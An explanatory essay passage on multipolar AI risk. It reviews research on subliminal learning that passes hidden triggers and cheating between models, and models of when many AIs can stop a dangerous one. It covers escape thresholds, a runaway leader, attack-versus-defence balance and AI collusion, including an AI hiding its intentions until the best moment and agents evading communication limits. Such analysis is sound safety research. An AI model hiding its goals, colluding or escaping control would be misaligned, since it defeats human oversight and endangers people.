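Self-improvement adds another source of correlation, because models help produce their successors' training data. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, found that a model can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers also began to prefer owls, even though a search of the data would have found no mention of them.

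More worrying traits can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when it saw one of those names, and never when it saw a man's name. It had partly inherited the hidden trigger without seeing the names or any French in training. In another experiment, the student of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model without the extra training.

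In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. The students also only partly inherited the traits, and Dubiński and colleagues found that how much they inherited depended heavily on the set-up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights instead of changing the existing ones. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced the effect by changing all the weights.

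The effect is much stronger between closely related models. When Tang and colleagues used the same small model as teacher and student, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any student in the control group. Among those students, the typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, and the typical increase was below one point. A developer's next model is therefore more likely to inherit a hidden trait from its predecessor if both were trained from the same weights than if the developer started from scratch.

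Traits can spread through ordinary training too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company unknowingly gave high rewards for creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. Its models then mentioned goblins more often with each generation. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes the company as saying that later training can spread such a habit, especially if it reuses the model's outputs. Employees noticed because goblins are conspicuous, and OpenAI removed the reward. They would have found it much harder to notice a goal that the models had reason to hide.

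Whether inherited flaws build up depends on how often developers remove them. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw, and every flaw passes to all later generations. The chance that the current model is flawed is then 9.6% after ten generations and 63% after a hundred. If each round of training has a 50% chance of removing an inherited flaw, that chance levels off at about 2%. Faster self-improvement would bring the hundredth generation sooner and leave people less time to examine each one. Any flaw they missed would be in the weights of every copy of the new model from its release.

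## Can other AIs keep a dangerous one in check?

If every copy of a model has the same flaw, there is no sound copy to raise the alarm, but another developer's AI might still notice and step in. Altman prefers many AIs to one because he hopes the good ones would restrain the occasional bad one.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support this view with a thought experiment. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is on humanity's side, whereas if many AGIs share power, about 10% of them will be. The philosophers think people would probably be safer with many, because even a minority of allies could protect their interests, much as small states gain influence by joining alliances. But they also think people could die as bystanders in long wars between AGIs, a danger that a single AGI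 would not bring.

The 10% share is reliable only if the AGIs turn out well or badly independently of one another. If every developer used a method that failed in the same way, there might be no allies at all. And a friendly minority helps only if it can hold back the rest.

### When do numbers help?

The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* models this idea. Each AI has a capability level, drawn at random independently of the others, and a probability p of turning against people. If one does, the others try to shut it down, and they succeed if their joint capability is greater than its own. The result depends on how well the others' capabilities combine.

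Suppose the other AIs don't combine their strength, so only the strongest of them counts. The strongest AI overall can then always escape and no other AI can, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that the strongest one turns dangerous. If p, the chance that any given AI turns dangerous, is 5%, the risk is 5% with one AI, ten or 200. If nobody could stop any of them, the risk would be 40% with ten and almost 100% with 200. The extra AIs cancel the danger they add, but people are no safer than with a single AI. If p rises with capability, adding AIs makes people less safe, because the strongest of 200 is probably stronger than the strongest of ten.

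Perfect cooperation changes the result, because an AI can then escape only if it is more capable than all the others combined. If every capability between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the chance that one of n AIs is that capable is 1/(n − 1)!. This is 1 in 2 for three AIs, 1 in 24 for five and 1 in 362,880 for ten. If p is 5%, the risk from ten AIs is about 1 in 7 million.

Real AIs would probably cooperate imperfectly, so the model includes a collaboration cost, c, between 0 and 1. It also includes a factor a, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching an escaped AI. The joint strength of M equally capable AIs is then:

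joint strength = a × M^(1 − c)

The table shows how many times as capable as each of the others a dangerous AI has to be to escape.

| How well the others work together | 10 AIs in total | 200 AIs in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the strongest counts | 1 | 1 |
| Imperfect cooperation (c = 0.5), escape easier than capture (a = 0.37) | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Imperfect cooperation (c = 0.5), escape and capture equally hard | 3 | 14 |
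| Perfect cooperation, escape and capture equally hard | 9 | 199 |

If cooperation is poor enough and escape is easy enough, even an AI of ordinary ability can get away. Each additional AI then adds to the risk, as in the formula for AIs that nobody can stop.

The post tests the model with simulations in which p averages 5% and c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The typical value of a is 0.37, because a dangerous AI could probably hide its intentions until the best moment to act. At an early stage, when the AIs have similar capabilities, the chance of catastrophe with ten AIs was at most 15% in 95% of cases. The same assumptions about p give almost exactly the same limit for one AI with no others to stop it, so this result is hardly reassuring. With 200 AIs, the chance was very probably 1% or less. At a later stage, when the AIs' capabilities differed more, a chance above 10%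 was still quite likely even with 200 AIs.

There may never be 200 AIs in the sense that the model requires. It draws each AI's capabilities independently and treats each failure as a separate event, but copies of one AI share their capabilities and many of their faults. Kokotajlo's figure of about ten minds is closer to the number of AIs that would differ in these ways, and ten gave little protection in the model. Even with 200 AIs, if one percentage point of the 5% risk came from a fault they all shared, the total risk could never fall below 1%, because the AIs meant to stop the dangerous one would be dangerous too. According to the post, correlated capabilities and secret cooperation among dangerous AIs could both change its results. The post still recommends having many AIs as a precaution in the early years of superhuman AI, but predicts that the protection will weaken, perhaps quickly.

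### How a leader escapes

The protection weakens because improvements multiply. Suppose each improvement makes an AI 10% more capable, and improvements arrive at random times. After an average of 25 improvements, an AI one standard deviation ahead has had five more than average, which makes it 1.6 times as capable as a typical one. After an average of 2,500, it has had 50 more and is 117 times as capable. Luck alone has produced a leader that the others may be unable to stop, even though all the AIs have improved at the same average rate.

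Self-improvement could widen the gap further. In the simulations, an AI's recent progress has no effect on how soon its next improvement comes. According to the post, an AI that has improved a lot recently might instead be "on a roll", or it might have used up its best ideas. These possibilities correspond to values of r, the returns to research, above and below 1 respectively. If each AI does its own research and r is above 1, the most capable AI also grows fastest, so its relative lead keeps increasing. If r is below 1, the leader slows down first and the others gradually catch up.

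A short lead in time can become a large lead in capability when progress speeds up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and everyone's capability doubles every six months. The leader is then 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If capability comes to double every month, the same three-month lead makes it eight times as capable. By the table's figures, that would be enough to escape from 199 others that cooperated imperfectly, if escape was easier than capture.

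Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion by comparing times instead of capabilities. In their simplest model, the first AGI attacks its rivals as soon as it can, and the second one prepares a defence as soon as it can. The leader wins if:

attack time < lag + defence time

If the second AGI is 90 days behind and needs 30 days to prepare its defence, any attack that takes less than 120 days will succeed. If the attack takes less than 90 days, no defence can work, because the attack will be over before the second AGI can start one. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag will probably last months while attacks and defences take days. They calculate at least a 92% chance that only one AGI remains.

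The model describes a particularly aggressive leader. It allows no bargaining, gives each side only one move, and leaves out any attempt by people to detect and disable the attacker. An AGI unsure of its lead might prefer to wait or negotiate.

### How far ahead is the leader now?

The opposing view is that no developer will get far enough ahead for this to matter, and the present gaps between public models support it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, the leading models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 Elo points of one another, so voters would have preferred the first to the fourth only about 53% of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek was 79 points behind the leader, so voters would have preferred the leader's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

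The leading models also had similar scores in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. The best models listed from OpenAI and Google both scored 53.

Moonshot has since published Kimi's weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a public closed model first reached the score of the best model with published weights. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American model with published weights, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several other major models released since 2024 were also between two and six months behind when their weights came out.

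Some tests show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts models with published weights six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills, which matter more for stopping a dangerous AI than popularity with voters. *How far behind are open models?* finds that they trail by about four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may therefore have tuned their models to the public tests, so rankings based on those tests may understate the gap.

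A steady gap in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, models with published weights have been behind by an average of four months, or eight points on its Capabilities Index. That implies progress of about 24 points a year. At the earlier pace of about 15 points a year, a four-month gap would be only five points.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Unreleased models are the most likely to matter, because a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have good reasons to keep it from competitors. The public evidence shows that AI progress has stayed fairly spread out among developers so far, while people still did an important part of the research, but it can't show whether this would last once research is fully automated.

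### Attack and defence

Rivals nearly as capable as a dangerous AI might still fail to stop it if attacking is easier than defending. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers often have the advantage. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing an engineered virus, and many viruses still have no cure. Power grids and similar systems may run software with known security flaws for years, because operators can't interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. More intelligence could help defenders design a cure or a software fix, but people would still have to manufacture the cure and install the fix.

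The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less certain about the overall balance between attack and defense. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. It also warns that work on AI for defense may speed up attacks, since the two use many of the same abilities.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that defensive AIs are also handicapped by having to obey the law. A private security company's AI could protect its clients' servers but might have few rights to act on anyone else's. A police AI could act only in its own country and only after a crime. A dangerous AI could break into servers, steal money and blackmail people. Defenders have some advantages in return, such as legal access to money and staff, public trust and the cooperation of governments.

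The same article argues that defence fails entirely if the attacker wins in any one field where victory is enough for a takeover. If there are five such fields and defenders have an independent 90% chance of holding each, they have only a 59% chance of holding all five. Additional AIs help most if they strengthen defence in the weakest field, since more protection where defence is already strong would hardly change the overall chance.

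The balance between attack and defence also affects whether it is good for followers to stay close behind. When more people have capable models, there are more potential defenders and more potential attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends spreading a technology widely if it mainly helps defenders, and restricting it if it mainly helps people cause catastrophes. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that disaster could follow even if every AGI obeyed its owner. Once many people had AGIs that could rapidly improve themselves, the most vicious owner could order an attack while the others were still hoping for peace.

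### Would the other AIs take people's side?

The redundancy model assumes that every AI except the dangerous one works for people. Yudkowsky questioned this assumption in a debate on the SL4 mailing list, an early forum for discussing advanced AI. Another member, Mark Waser, had proposed having several friendly AIs, so that if one made a disastrous change to its own goals, the others could outvote it. Waser argued that a well-engineered system does not rely on any single part whose failure would be fatal.

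Yudkowsky (2004), in *One or more AIs??*, replied with the example of a messenger who has three vital parts, such as knees and a heart, each with a 10% chance of failing on the journey. One messenger fails 27% of the time, and two separate messengers both fail 7% of the time. If the two could merge into one messenger with a spare of each part, that messenger would fail 3% of the time. People send several messengers because human bodies can't merge, but that doesn't show that several AIs are safer than one AI with built-in spares.

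This answers Waser's argument about accidental breakdowns, but a bad goal differs from a broken part because an AI that wanted to keep its new goal might disable its own spare parts. That would be harder if the spares were separate AIs on other companies' servers. Waser had already said that an AI with sufficiently separate parts should count as several AIs, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what counts as one AI.

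Yudkowsky's other argument is more serious. He imagines one AI that cares only about making paperclips and another that cares only about making staples. If they are about equally strong, they might divide the solar system between them to avoid a war. That would include everything people use, since neither AI has any reason to leave people a share. A balance of power protects people only if they have power themselves or a powerful party shares their interests. Yudkowsky therefore sees getting 1,000 AIs to treat people well as much the same problem as getting one to.

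This argument depends on none of the AIs caring about people. If a tenth of them did, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, they could demand that any agreement include people. How much they could get would depend on how much the others needed their cooperation.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can prevent such agreements by controlling the conditions in which AIs work. He imagines some AIs proposing plans, others looking for faults in them, and people choosing between them. An AI that wanted to deceive people would then need all the critics to stay silent.

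| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Effect of one AI refusing | The plan can go ahead | The plan fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Restricted |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Different for each AI |

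Numbers are a protection here because one honest critic can spoil a deception, though extra copies of the same critic would add little.

Drexler's case is reasonable for AIs that answer questions in an arrangement that people control, but weaker for AIs acting freely in the world. A group attempting a takeover may not need every AI to join, so a few refusals wouldn't necessarily stop it. Restrictions on communication can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents found one another in July 2026. The protections also conflict to some extent, because AIs that communicate freely and work well together are better at containing a dangerous one but also better placed to collude at people's expense.

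### One project or several?

Governments could remove rival developers by merging the leading AI companies into one project or closing all but one. Davidson and Hadshar examine this for Western countries, in practice mostly the United States. A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, so it could spend more time on safety, and it would avoid the unilateralist's curse among Western companies. It would probably also be more secure, because thieves would have fewer systems to break into and the government would help more.

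But each of these benefits could be small. Teams inside a single project might still race each other. Separate companies also compete to look responsible, and they have reasons to find faults in one another's systems. A single project would be a more tempting target for theft. China might respond by centralising and speeding up its own work, which would pressure the American project to hurry.

Davidson and Hadshar mainly object that a single project would concentrate power. Outsiders would have less access to advanced AI, and fewer independent experts could discover that someone had secretly made the AI loyal to a small group. Rules could require the project to share its models and accept outside checks, but a powerful enough project might ignore them. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain and think that how well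 people run either arrangement matters more.

They accept that self-improvement could produce a single dominant project even if no government wanted one, and suggest three ways to limit the leader's advantage:

- Outsiders could oversee how it trains and uses its AI.
- It could have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.
- It could have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

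The last two would preserve the check on the leader by helping followers keep up. They would also give more developers dangerous abilities sooner, so their value depends on whether those abilities help defenders more than attackers.

### When no single AI is dangerous

Even AIs that would never attempt a takeover can cause harm through the way they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when AIs with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when AIs with different goals fail to agree on an outcome that would leave some of them better off and none worse off. Collusion happens when AIs cooperate in ways people don't want.

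To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the two are incompatible, and the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

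Conflict can arise when each AI serves its own side well. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of AIs shared a resource, such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Once one AI took too much, the others often did the same. In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, AIs played the leaders of eight countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some form, even when they had peaceful alternatives.

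The evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed and both used them, profit margins rose by 28%. The algorithms seem to have learned to keep prices high by not undercutting each other. They were much simpler than today's AI, and nobody had to instruct them to collude.

The experiments used models that are now old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, because these come from what the AIs or their owners want, and greater ability could make them worse. More instances also have more opportunities to interact. Developers mostly test each AI alone, so they could find every one safe and still miss problems that arise when the AIs interact.
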